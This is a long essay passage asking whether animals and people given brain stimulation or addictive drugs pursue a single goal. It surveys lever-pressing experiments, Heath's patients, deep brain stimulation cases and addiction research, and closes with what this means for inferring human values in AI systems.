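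Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested whether 16 rats would give up water or food for brain stimulation. The rats first had half an hour a day to press a lever for water, and later half an hour a day to press for food. In each case the researchers then added a second lever that delivered the stimulation. Eight rats almost completely gave up water, and the same eight gave up food. Seven of them had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. None of the rats that went on eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle.

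Rossi and Stutz had recorded exactly when each rat stimulated itself. They then switched off the stimulation lever and played the recording back, so the rat got the same bursts without working for them. All the rats, including the eight that had stopped eating and drinking, pressed for food and water about as much as they did with no stimulation, or more, so the current had not taken away their hunger or thirst.

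*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received continuous stimulation of the same bundle for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight levelled off within one to three weeks and then rose. The paper's claim that this refutes the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat goes too far, since these rats never had to choose between stimulation and food. But the weight data agree with Rossi and Stutz's result that stimulation alone doesn't make a rat starve.

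### Why a rat that wanted only stimulation should eat

Starving might look like proof that stimulation was a rat's only goal, but it is a poor way to get more stimulation. Suppose a rat can spend an hour a day at the levers. If it never eats, it gets 60 minutes of stimulation a day and dies after eight days. If it spends a quarter of the hour eating, it gets 45 minutes a day and lives. (These figures are invented.)

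| End of day | Total minutes if it never eats | Total minutes if it eats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 |
| 8 | 480 | 360 |
| 10 | 480 | 450 |
| 11 | 480 | 495 |
| 365 | 480 | 16,425 |

The rat that eats has had more stimulation by the eleventh day than the rat that doesn't, and 34 times as much after a year. An animal that planned ahead and had stimulation as its only goal would therefore eat, just as Bostrom's sand-counting machine would protect itself so that it could keep counting.

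A monist could reply that the rat has one goal but cares mostly about getting it now. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal reports that a reward is worth less the longer it is delayed, and that this seems to hold for stimulation as well as for natural rewards. Suppose, for simplicity, that each day's delay multiplies the value of stimulation by *d*. Starving is then worth 60(1 − *d*⁸)/(1 − *d*), and eating is worth 45/(1 − *d*) over a long life. Starving is worth more if *d*⁸ is less than a quarter, which means *d* is below about 0.84. So a rat that valued tomorrow's stimulation at 80% of today's would get more of what it wanted by starving. Real rats probably don't do anything like this calculation, and there is no reason to think they know that missing meals will kill them.

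This reply explains why the rats starved, but it makes their other behaviour harder to explain. When Rossi and Stutz gave stimulation for free, the eight rats that had stopped eating went back to working for food. If they were too short-sighted to eat for the sake of future stimulation, they must have wanted the food, or relief from hunger, independently of stimulation. Even if they pressed the food lever only from habit, they had learned the habit by working for food when they were hungry.

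Stimulation dominated those eight rats' behavior while they had to earn it, but they showed interest in food again once they no longer had to.

### Stimulation against sugar, salt and water

In *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic stimulation* (1994), Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal measured how strong brain stimulation had to be before a rat would give up sugar for it. Rats chose between a burst of current, which varied in strength, and a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth. They took the sugar when the current was weak, even at strengths they had worked quite hard for when no sugar was available. When the current was strong enough, they took the stimulation every time.

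In a second test, the rats chose between stimulation alone and the same stimulation together with sugar that they liked as much as the stimulation. Five of the six preferred both. A rat that wanted only stimulation would not have cared whether sugar came with it, and would never have chosen sugar over weak stimulation.

Animals don't always prefer strong brain stimulation to other rewards. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), rats chose between stimulation and sugar pellets. They either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference, depending on the frequency of the current and the size of the sugar reward. But in other tasks they worked more steadily for stimulation than for food, partly because stimulation didn't fill them up.

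Shizgal takes the competition between sugar and current, and the way they add up, as evidence that the rat's brain values both on a common scale. He thinks that with a natural reward such as food, one system identifies what and where it is, another tracks when it comes, and a third computes how good it is at the moment. The electrode sends a strong signal to the third system but nothing intelligible to the first, so the rat learns that the lever gives it something valuable but can't tell what it is.

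Two further experiments suggest that the brain adjusts the values of salt and sugar separately, according to what the body needs, before it puts them on the common scale, and that the current acts after that adjustment. When Conover, Shizgal and Barbara Woodside used a drug to lower the rats' sodium, salt solution became much more valuable to them, but stimulation did not. When Conover and Shizgal let a large amount of sugar solution build up in a rat's gut, additional sugar lost much of its appeal and sometimes became unpleasant, while stimulation lost little or none.

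At some other sites, the animal's bodily needs did change how much it wanted the current. Olds describes a rat that pressed three times as much when hungry as when full, though only at one level of current. A castrated rat with an electrode at a different site stopped pressing when its testosterone ran low and started again after an injection. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain-stimulation reward in the monkey*, recorded from 764 neurons that responded to stimulation at rewarding sites. About 14% also responded to the sight or taste of food, but only when the monkey was hungry. Stimulation may therefore stand in for food at one electrode and for sex at another. If so, two animals that did nothing but press levers might still have different goals.

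A monist could say that rats want a high reading on the common scale, whether it comes from sugar, salt or brain stimulation, instead of claiming that they want only stimulation. None of these experiments rules out this view. But if we can tell how high the reading is only by seeing what the rat chooses, the view fits every choice the rat could make. Researchers could test it if they found the neurons that carry the signal and recorded from them, as Shizgal hoped to do. They would also need to show that the rat wanted the signal itself, and wasn't just using it to choose between food, salt and water.

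A rat's preference can also reverse within minutes. In experiments from 1964 and 1982, thirsty rats chose stimulation over water if they had just received a free burst of stimulation, but chose water if they hadn't. Shizgal suggests that the free burst makes them expect more. (A free burst can't be the whole explanation of why rats seek stimulation, because rats in one of Olds's mazes ran straight to the lever at the start of each day, before receiving any current.) The free burst didn't make the rats less thirsty, so they presumably still wanted water when they chose stimulation.

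### Raising the price

Another way to compare rewards is to make the animal press more times for each one. Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson did this in 1981 with rats that could get food and brain stimulation only by working for them in the test box. As the number of presses required rose, the rats worked harder to keep up the amount of food they ate but took much less stimulation. Economists would call their demand for food inelastic and their demand for stimulation elastic.

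The number of presses required for each reward can greatly change a rat's apparent priorities, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rat needs 300 pellets a day and can manage 9,000 presses. If each reward takes one press, the rat can get all its food and still earn 8,700 bursts of current, so 97% of its presses go on stimulation. If each reward takes 20 presses, the same 300 pellets take 6,000 presses, and the other 3,000 earn only 150 bursts. Someone who saw the rat only when each reward took one press might think it had hardly any interest in food.

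If stimulation were the rat's only goal, it would have little reason to cut back so much when stimulation took more work to get, except to save its strength. The rat's pursuit of food here is closer to what we would expect of a single goal. But these results don't prove that it wants food for its own sake, because it might also protect its food supply to stay alive and earn more stimulation. That explanation requires foresight that the starving rats lacked.

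In *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, Green and Rachlin varied how much work rats had to do for one reward relative to another. When the two rewards were food and water, the rats didn't switch readily to the one that took less work, presumably because water is no use to a rat that needs food. They switched much more readily between stimulation and either food or water. If a rat takes more food when stimulation requires more work, it is trading one for the other. It may treat stimulation as a substitute for both food and water because, as Shizgal suggests, it can't tell which need the stimulation is supposed to meet.

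### Drugs, sweet water and company

In 1978 Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster let three rhesus monkeys choose between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days. The monkeys almost always chose cocaine, and they lost weight. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise reported that 90% of rats with unlimited access to cocaine died within 30 days. These deaths are weaker evidence about the rats' goals than they seem, because cocaine is poisonous in large amounts and a rat cannot know which dose will kill it.

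Many animals choose differently when the alternative is more attractive or the drug isn't already affecting them. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and her colleagues offered rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. The preference persisted at higher doses of cocaine and in rats that had already increased their cocaine use. The rats seem to have wanted the taste, since saccharin has no calories that could keep them alive to take more cocaine later.

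Lenoir's rats had several minutes between choices, which gave each dose time to wear off. In 2016 Youna Vandaele and colleagues found that rats shifted towards cocaine when the choices came so close together that the rats were still under the drug's influence. This may help explain why the monkeys in 1978, which could have a dose every 15 minutes for days, ignored their food. A recent reward can make one goal dominant for a while, as the free burst of current did for the thirsty rats.

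In 2018, Marco Venniro and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a short time with another rat. The rats chose the other rat almost every time. They did so at different doses, after long periods of drug use, and even when they scored high on a measure of addiction. They took more of the drug when the researchers delayed access to the other rat or punished them for choosing it.

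We would expect the last result from animals that trade one goal against another. It is hard to explain if addicted rats want only the drug, because they would then have no reason to choose another rat's company, even when it came immediately and without punishment. These rats lived in laboratory cages, and some had spent long periods alone, which could make company more valuable to them than usual, but the drug had not destroyed their interest in it.

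### Stimulation that comes with a shock

An electrode affects every nerve fibre near its tip, so it is hard to tell which cells make the animal seek more stimulation. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and their colleagues avoided this problem by using mice whose dopamine neurons respond to light. Dopamine is a chemical messenger central to reward. The mice learned to eagerly press a lever that switched on a light inside their brains.

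In 2018 the researchers reported that about 60% of the mice kept pressing when it also brought a risk of an electric shock to the feet, while the rest largely stopped. Avoiding pain clearly mattered too for the mice that stopped. The others may have thought the stimulation was worth the pain, as Olds's rats did until he raised the shock far enough. The researchers would have had to keep raising the shock to find out whether these mice would accept any amount of pain.

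Pascoli's group also found that in the mice that persisted, the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps evaluate options, to the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions, had become stronger. When the researchers strengthened this connection in mice that had given up, the mice began pressing again despite the shocks. Weakening it in mice that had persisted made them more likely to stop. Compulsive pressing may therefore come from a change in how the brain turns competing goals into action, even if the mouse still cares about pain.

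Dopamine stimulation also seems to be more compelling than cocaine, which affects other neurotransmitters too. In 2021 Yue Li, Pascoli, Lüscher and others studied mice with a genetic change that prevented cocaine from raising their serotonin. More of these mice than ordinary mice kept taking cocaine when it came with a shock. Cocaine's effect on serotonin thus seems to restrain its use, a restraint that direct stimulation of dopamine neurons lacks. Even so, four in ten of Pascoli's mice gave up direct stimulation to avoid the shocks.

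## People with access to brain stimulation or addictive drugs

A few people have had much the same choice as Olds's rats. In 1950 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues at Tulane University began putting electrodes in patients' brains, and they later gave some patients a button to switch on the current themselves. The best-known patient, whom Heath called B-19, pressed his button 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away.

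That is about 500 presses an hour, or a tenth of the rate of many of Olds's rats. The sessions were too short to show whether B-19 would have stopped to eat or sleep.

### Heath's patients

Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that B-19 described feeling pleasure, alertness, goodwill and sexual arousal. He was 24 and, according to The New York Review of Books, had told Heath that he lived with the idea of suicide every day. He may have protested because he was losing a rare relief from misery. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* says that the current could make despairing patients smile and talk, but their symptoms came back when it stopped. Colvile (2016) notes in *The man who fried gay people’s brains* that Heath admitted the current did much less for people who were already contented.

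B-19 also stayed interested in things other than the button. Heath was trying to make him heterosexual, and hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while the electrodes were in place. The stimulation made B-19 more interested in sex. A hedonist could say that he wanted sexual pleasure all along, but the button alone evidently didn't give him enough of it.

Other patients had different reasons for pressing. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly, who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. His favourite button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he may have pressed it for pleasure, to reach orgasm or to stay awake.

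In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded that patients would press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of his patients kept pressing a button that irritated him because it seemed to bring him close to a memory he couldn't quite recall. Some people told the psychologist Elliot Valenstein that many of Heath's patients pressed only because they thought Heath wanted them to.

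By the content test, stimulation was not a goal that all these people shared. The man with the elusive memory pressed only as a means of recovering it, and he would presumably have stopped once he remembered.

Heath's results call for caution, partly because Valenstein found that he lacked proper controls and read what he wanted into his data. Heath's treatment of patients was a more serious problem. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that the program lasted three decades and involved about 100 people. Two of the first patients died of brain abscesses after the surgery, and others had seizures and infections. Heath's group later gave LSD and mescaline to patients with schizophrenia to study the psychosis these drugs provoked.

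Consent was often doubtful or missing. B-19 was in police custody on a drug charge when he agreed to take part, although one of Heath's former colleagues told Colvile that B-19 had approached Heath for help. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, discuss a 1963 experiment in which Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button, and kept changing which part of his brain each one stimulated. Stimulation at some sites was unpleasant. The published report contains no statement that he had consented to the experiment or understood its purpose.

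### A woman who asked for limits

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most extreme human case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon found that the electrode also produced erotic sensations.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a report on a woman who stimulated her own brain through an implant. At her worst, she did so all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She turned the dial so often that she developed a chronic sore on her fingertip, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. Over the last two years that the report covers, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from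 herself and became almost completely inactive.

Stimulation dominated her life for much longer than it dominated B-19's. But at times she begged someone to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back after a short break. If stimulation had been her only goal, she would have had no reason to ask for limits, unless she hoped that a break would make the effect stronger. Her anxiety, her health and her neglected family are more likely reasons. By the trade-off test, she was sometimes willing to give up stimulation for something else, though not for long.

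Her inactivity is also hard to interpret. Portenoy and colleagues found that stimulation weakened the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities. Someone in that state may do very little even if she still cares about many things.

### Modern deep brain stimulation

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation mainly to treat Parkinson's disease, and they have tried it for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. Doctors usually control the settings, so patients can't press a button for more. Exceptions include a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that switching his device off and on gave him a morphine-like feeling, which he grew fond of.

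A 2012 case raises the question of what patients would choose. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a young German man with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward circuitry. His doctors tried different voltages and asked him how he felt. The New York Review of Books gives his answers:

| Setting | How he felt |
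|---|---|
| 1 volt | Sad and anxious |
| 3 volts | Relatively happy |
| 4 volts | No anxiety, and happiness of 10 out of 10 |
| 5 volts | So euphoric that he felt he was losing control |

A brain stimulation patient asked for four volts, but his doctors refused and chose three. The Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* uses the case to ask whether patients or doctors should decide.

The man wanted more happiness than his doctors would allow, but he didn't ask for the strongest current. He may have given up some euphoria to stay in control, which would mean he cared about both. Or he may have found five volts less pleasant, as a hedonist would expect. He had already rated his happiness at four volts as high as the scale went. He also chose after a short trial, so we can't infer much about what he would have done with the controls at home.

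Stimulation of the same region sometimes gives people new interests. A Dutchman his doctors called Mr. B received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but about six months later he fell in love with Johnny Cash's songs. He wanted to hear the music rather than feel the current. He lost all interest in Cash when the batteries ran down and regained it when his doctors restored the power.

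In 2008 Schlaepfer and his colleagues reported similar effects in people with depression. Most couldn't tell whether the current was on. But when the doctors switched it on, two patients mentioned things they wanted to do, and neither asked for more stimulation. One man remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, which he did the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier.

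Stimulating reward circuits may even make some people less single-minded. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) tested a patient with severe alcohol addiction, who gambled more carefully with the stimulation on than off. Koivuniemi and Otto mention another man whose drinking problem improved markedly after doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens to treat anxiety.

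Doctors have also stimulated part of the medial forebrain bundle in patients. This is the tract that some of Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food to have stimulated. *The Heart Asks Pleasure First*, which draws on more than 75 such patient cases, describes benefits for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Unlike the rats, these patients didn't have to give up meals or anything else to get the stimulation.

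Modern electrodes can still have strong effects on mood. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) present a recent case on video in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*. But *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that about two-thirds of the contacts on these electrodes have no notable effect on mood. So we can't assume that everyone with an electrode in the reward system has had access to intense pleasure and turned it down.

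### Wanting without liking

Research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson suggests that B-19 could have pressed constantly even if the current didn't feel wonderful. They distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of having something, from *wanting*, a pull towards it that reminders of the thing can set off. This pull is different from a considered judgment that something would be good to have. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence.

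How hard an animal works for a reward measures wanting, so researchers needed another way to measure liking. Babies and rats both lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Researchers can put sugar solution directly into a rat's mouth and count these reactions.

Berridge and his colleagues found that rats stopped wanting food but still liked it after losing 98–99% of the dopamine in the main brain areas involved. The rats never chose to eat or drink, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted sugar, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Most scientists in the 1980s thought that dopamine produced pleasure, which would have meant that these rats enjoyed sugar less.

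When researchers instead increased dopamine activity, rats worked harder for food but showed no more signs of enjoying it. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they didn't seem to enjoy sugar any more than usual and, if anything, seemed to find it slightly disgusting.

In people too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, but they rate the taste of chocolate milkshakes as highly as anyone else does. Drugs that imitate dopamine can increase wanting. By one estimate, up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take them develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients crave far more of another medicine, L-Dopa, than their doctors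 prescribe, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

Robinson and Berridge use this distinction to explain addiction. Repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to drugs and to reminders of them, sometimes for years. The person then wants the drug more and more, while liking it no more than before. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, but their liking for it stayed high and stable.

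In one experiment, researchers made rats want something painful by stimulating part of the amygdala whenever a rat came near a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats kept returning to touch it, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. A hedonist could say that they came back because the stimulation itself felt good. Robinson and Berridge say that the stimulation doesn't increase liking, though it is hard to prove that a rat feels no pleasure at all.

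People can also seek a drug without noticing any effect. In an experiment by the psychologist Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach think many "pleasure electrodes" produced wanting with little liking. They point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying the stimulation felt good, and that it made B-19 want sex instead of serving as a substitute for it. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge describes B-19 as very sexually aroused. The man with narcolepsy, who kept pressing for an orgasm that never came, fits this explanation well. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that Heath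 reported sexual arousal in 54 patients, but never an orgasm.

However, Moan and Heath (1972) say in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that B-19 reported and showed pleasure and euphoria. Given Heath's other errors, this isn't strong evidence, but the German patient's rating of his happiness at 10 out of 10 is stronger. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may give real pleasure, and that others relieve pain or distress. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that the brain's circuits for liking are much smaller and more fragile than its circuits for wanting, so electrodes that mainly produce wanting may be more common.

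If this is right, the current may drive people to press a button all day without giving them much that they enjoy or value, so they may not have found what they wanted most all along. That is a problem for anyone who uses wireheading to defend hedonism, since a hedonist has to say that these people press for pleasure.

### Drug users who choose money

Very few people have brain electrodes, but many have taken addictive drugs. If an addicted person wanted only the drug, no other reward, however large, should persuade them to skip a dose unless it helped them get more of the drug later.

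The neuroscientist Carl Hart and his colleagues at Columbia University tested whether regular users of crack cocaine would choose money over the drug. The participants, who weren't seeking treatment, lived on a hospital ward. Each day they smoked a sample dose, then chose several times between another dose of the same size and $5, given as cash or a shopping voucher when they left. They usually took the drug when the dose was large, but were more likely to take the $5 when the dose was small. Hart says that in later experiments, which also included methamphetamine users, every participant chose the money when he offered $20.

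A monist could reply that the money would buy more drugs after the study. Vouchers for goods are less useful for that, and some treatment programs rely on them. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and his colleagues reported a trial with 40 people addicted to cocaine. All of them received counselling, but half could also earn vouchers by passing urine tests three times a week for 12 weeks. Staff bought the goods so that patients never handled cash. The first clean test earned $2.50, and each one after that earned $1.25 more than the last. Every three clean tests in a row earned a $10 bonus, and a failed test reset the payment to $2.50. Someone who passed all 36 tests would earn $997.50.

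In the group with vouchers, 75% finished the 24-week treatment, compared with 40% of the others. Their average unbroken stretch without cocaine was 11.7 weeks, against 6.0. Both groups had come for help, so they already wanted to stop, but the vouchers seem to have given some people the extra reason they needed. We would expect this if people have several goals, because it is hard to see why someone who wanted only cocaine would give it up for rewards such as a fishing licence.

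Both kinds of study show that drug users can trade the drug for other things, but not that they find it easy. Hart's participants knew they could use cocaine again after they left, and many of Higgins's patients used it again despite the vouchers.

### Whether addiction is a choice

In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman used evidence of this kind to argue more broadly that drug use in addiction is voluntary, in the sense that its consequences can change it. He thinks taking drugs is more like winking, which you can pay someone to do, than like blinking when dust gets in your eye, which payment can't prevent.

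He pointed to national surveys in which most people who had ever had a drug addiction no longer had one, often without treatment and usually by about the age of 30. They tended to give reasons such as family, work and money for quitting. In research on American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, only about 12% relapsed in the three years after they came home. By the duration test, even a powerful addiction usually lasts for only part of someone's life.

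Heyman also explained how a person could keep choosing a drug that makes her life worse. She may compare only today's options, although each day of drug use lowers the value of the days that follow. Suppose *n* is the number of days she has used the drug in the last ten. Using it today is worth 13 − *n* to her, and abstaining is worth 10 − *n*. (These figures are invented, and include everything she cares about.)

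| Days of use in the last ten | Value of using today | Value of abstaining today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

Using the drug is always worth 3 more today than not using it, so someone who considers only today will use it every day and end up with 3 a day. If she never used it, she would have 10 a day. If she stops after ten days of use, her first week of abstinence is worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which adds up to 21, the same as a week of using. Her total is higher than if she had kept using only from the eighth day on. She could therefore take the drug every day for years even though she also wants health, friends and a job for their own sake.

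Robinson and Berridge agree with Heyman that people with addictions respond to incentives and often resist temptation. But they think addiction can still be compulsive, because an unusually strong desire can distort a person's choices without removing them. They compare addiction to starvation. A starving person could refuse food once or several times, but few could refuse it every time.

Whether someone relapses depends on how many temptations they face as well as how strong each one is. Suppose a man who has stopped using cocaine meets three reminders of it a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each. If the outcomes are independent, his chance of resisting all of them for 100 days is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so he would very likely relapse. Judging his goals by the relapse alone would ignore nearly every choice he made about the drug.

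Robinson and Berridge also think that many people who quit without help never developed the lasting changes their theory describes. This is plausible, but it would be circular if the only sign of those changes were a failure to quit. Brain scans give some independent evidence, because drug cues seem to cause stronger reactions in the reward circuits of people who later relapse.

The two sides disagree less than it seems about whether addicted people have a single goal. Heyman argues that addicted people weigh the drug against other things, though badly. Robinson and Berridge argue that the drug has an abnormally strong pull, but that the person may sincerely want to stop. The pull also comes and goes. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they can't smoke, and start to crave a cigarette as the plane nears landing.

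### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Someone can want a drug intensely and also wish that he didn't want it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a person, the *unwilling addict*, who hates his addiction and always struggles against it but always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire, which is about one's other desires, a second-order desire.

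Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain. By doing so, he makes that desire more truly his own and can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not really his. Frankfurt contrasted him with a *willing addict*, who is glad to be addicted and would try to renew his craving if it faded, and with a *wanton*, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

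The unwilling addict is not an exception to pluralism under either of two definitions of a terminal goal. If a terminal goal is anything a person is moved to pursue for its own sake, the drug may qualify, but his wish to be free of it shows that he has at least one other goal, such as his health, his children's respect or control over his own life. If a terminal goal must be something he accepts as worth having, the drug doesn't qualify.

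The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't obviously more the person's own than the desire it is about. A man might be ashamed of being gay, as many were in B-19's time, and want to be rid of his attraction to men, but that wouldn't make the attraction any less his. This is a good reason to use the broader definition and count a desire as a terminal goal if the person pursues its object for its own sake, even if he rejects the desire.

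Some urges barely meet even that definition. *True vignettes*, a collection of cases about Parkinson's disease, describes a woman who developed an interest in vacuum cleaners while taking a drug that imitates dopamine. She bought several, and still looked at them whenever she visited a department store, although she found the interest bizarre. She saw nothing to value in it, so she wasn't rejecting something she valued. But her behavior was more than a reflex, since she went to the shop, chose the machines and thought of reasons to buy them. Addicted people plan even more elaborately to get drugs, so we can't dismiss their desire as a reflex either.

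The willing addict is a better candidate for having a single goal, because he doesn't fight his craving, but he may still have other goals. He may, for example, love his wife, enjoy football and want to live.

### Whether stronger stimulation would leave only one goal

The best argument for treating wireheading as an exception is that a free, safe and much stronger stimulator might leave most people wanting nothing else, and nobody has tried one. B-19 had his button for only a few hours at a time. Doctors limit the stimulation modern patients receive, and most electrode contacts have little effect on mood. Drugs cost money, wear off and make people ill.

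Some animal evidence supports this. When researchers paired amygdala stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued only the reward paired with stimulation and ignored the other. Few people have used brain stimulation because it has required surgery, but it may not always. *Investigating low intensity focused ultrasound pulsation in anhedonic depression* describes ways of reaching the nucleus accumbens with ultrasound from outside the skull. So far researchers have used this method to reduce drug cravings.

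Some people argue, much as Morillo did, that everyone's true goal is to make their reward system fire, so wireheads would be the first people to achieve it.

This doesn't follow, even if everyone who tried the stimulator became devoted to it. Suppose a drug made people care about nothing except counting grains of sand. We wouldn't conclude that counting sand had been their goal all along, because the drug would have changed what they wanted. A stimulator acts directly on the circuits that produce wanting, so it could also change people's goals.

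To find out what people want now, we should ask whether they would choose the stimulator if they had not yet been affected by it. Tomasik similarly distinguishes judging a change by the goals someone has beforehand from judging it by the goals they would have afterwards. He imagines a parent whose utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. Suppose her happiness is 6 and each child's is 8, so her utility is 14. A stimulator would raise her own happiness to 10, but she would neglect the children and theirs would fall to 3. Her utility would then be 13, so she would refuse. She might stop caring about the children once she was using it, and so have no regrets, but that is no reason for her to accept it now.

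If the stimulator raised her own happiness to 12 instead, the total would be 15 and she would accept. Choosing to wirehead therefore doesn't show that a person has only one goal. She might still care about her children and decide, perhaps shamefully, that the pleasure was worth more. Most people say they would refuse the experience machine, but it is easier to refuse an imaginary pleasure than one you have already felt.

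The stimulator might still create a person with a single terminal goal. To check, we could give her the same test as Alexander the Great, a chance to save her child's life by saying one word while the current stayed on. If she understood the offer but didn't care enough to say the word, and was just as indifferent to everything else except the stimulation, she would be an exception. None of the known patients comes close. If her indifference ended when the current was turned off, as Mr. B's interest in Johnny Cash did when his batteries ran down, she would be an exception only while the stimulation lasted.

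## What this implies for models of human values

The doctors who refused to give the German patient four volts had to judge what he really wanted. Designers of AI systems face the same kind of question far more often, because they want these systems to act on people's values even in situations nobody has given instructions for. Many try to infer those values from people's behaviour.

One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which earn the most reward, a numerical score chosen by its designers. In the inverse version, the program observes a person and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores situations and actions) that would explain what the person does.

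A program that assumes a person has a single goal can make serious mistakes. When music cost one coin an hour, Ana spent all ten of her coins on it. A program that concluded she wanted only music would keep buying it for her if the price rose to three coins an hour. She would get 3.3 hours of music, worth about 6.7 to her, when she could have had ten hours of tennis, worth 10.

A program can also mistake a means for an end. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a woman who gets vaccinated to avoid catching flu. A program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then keep arranging vaccinations for her after she had become immune, and would have no reason to warn her that a colleague had flu.

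More observation would correct both of these mistakes. Other mistakes are harder to correct.

### The man who drinks every night

Suppose a man drinks every evening and says every morning that he wants to stop. Here are two explanations, with invented numbers:

| | He prefers drinking and plans well | He prefers his health and plans badly |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of drinking tonight | 3 | 3 |
| Cost to him tomorrow | 2 | 8 |
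| Share of that cost he considers in the evening | All of it | A quarter |
| How good drinking seems in the evening | +1 | +1 |
| What drinking is really worth to him | +1 | −5 |

Both explanations predict that he will drink tonight, and they predict the same response to a higher price or a worse hangover. If the hangover were twice as bad, for example, then on either explanation he would that evening weigh it at 4 and stay sober. But someone who wanted to help him would leave the bottle alone if the first explanation were true and hide it if the second were.

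In each explanation, the man has two goals, pleasure and health. An observer who assumed that he had only one would probably ignore what he said in the morning and decide that he wanted to drink.

Many researchers allow for mistakes by assuming that people are roughly rational but make random errors. In a common version, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If the man drinks on 29 nights out of 30, the inferred value of drinking exceeds that of not drinking by ln 29, or about 3.4. If he drinks on 299 nights out of 300, the gap grows to about 5.7. The method works for occasional slips, but if he makes the same mistake every evening, each repetition counts as further evidence that he prefers to drink.

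His behavior in the morning may not show which explanation is right. Suppose he pours away the rest of the bottle, much as the woman with the electrode in her thalamus begged someone to limit her access to it. That fits the second explanation, that he neglects tomorrow only in the evening. But it also fits a third, that he really does prefer drinking and judges badly only in the morning, when he feels ill. His words don't settle the question either, since he may be saying what his wife wants to hear.

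### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is completely general. The paper divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is true even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation.

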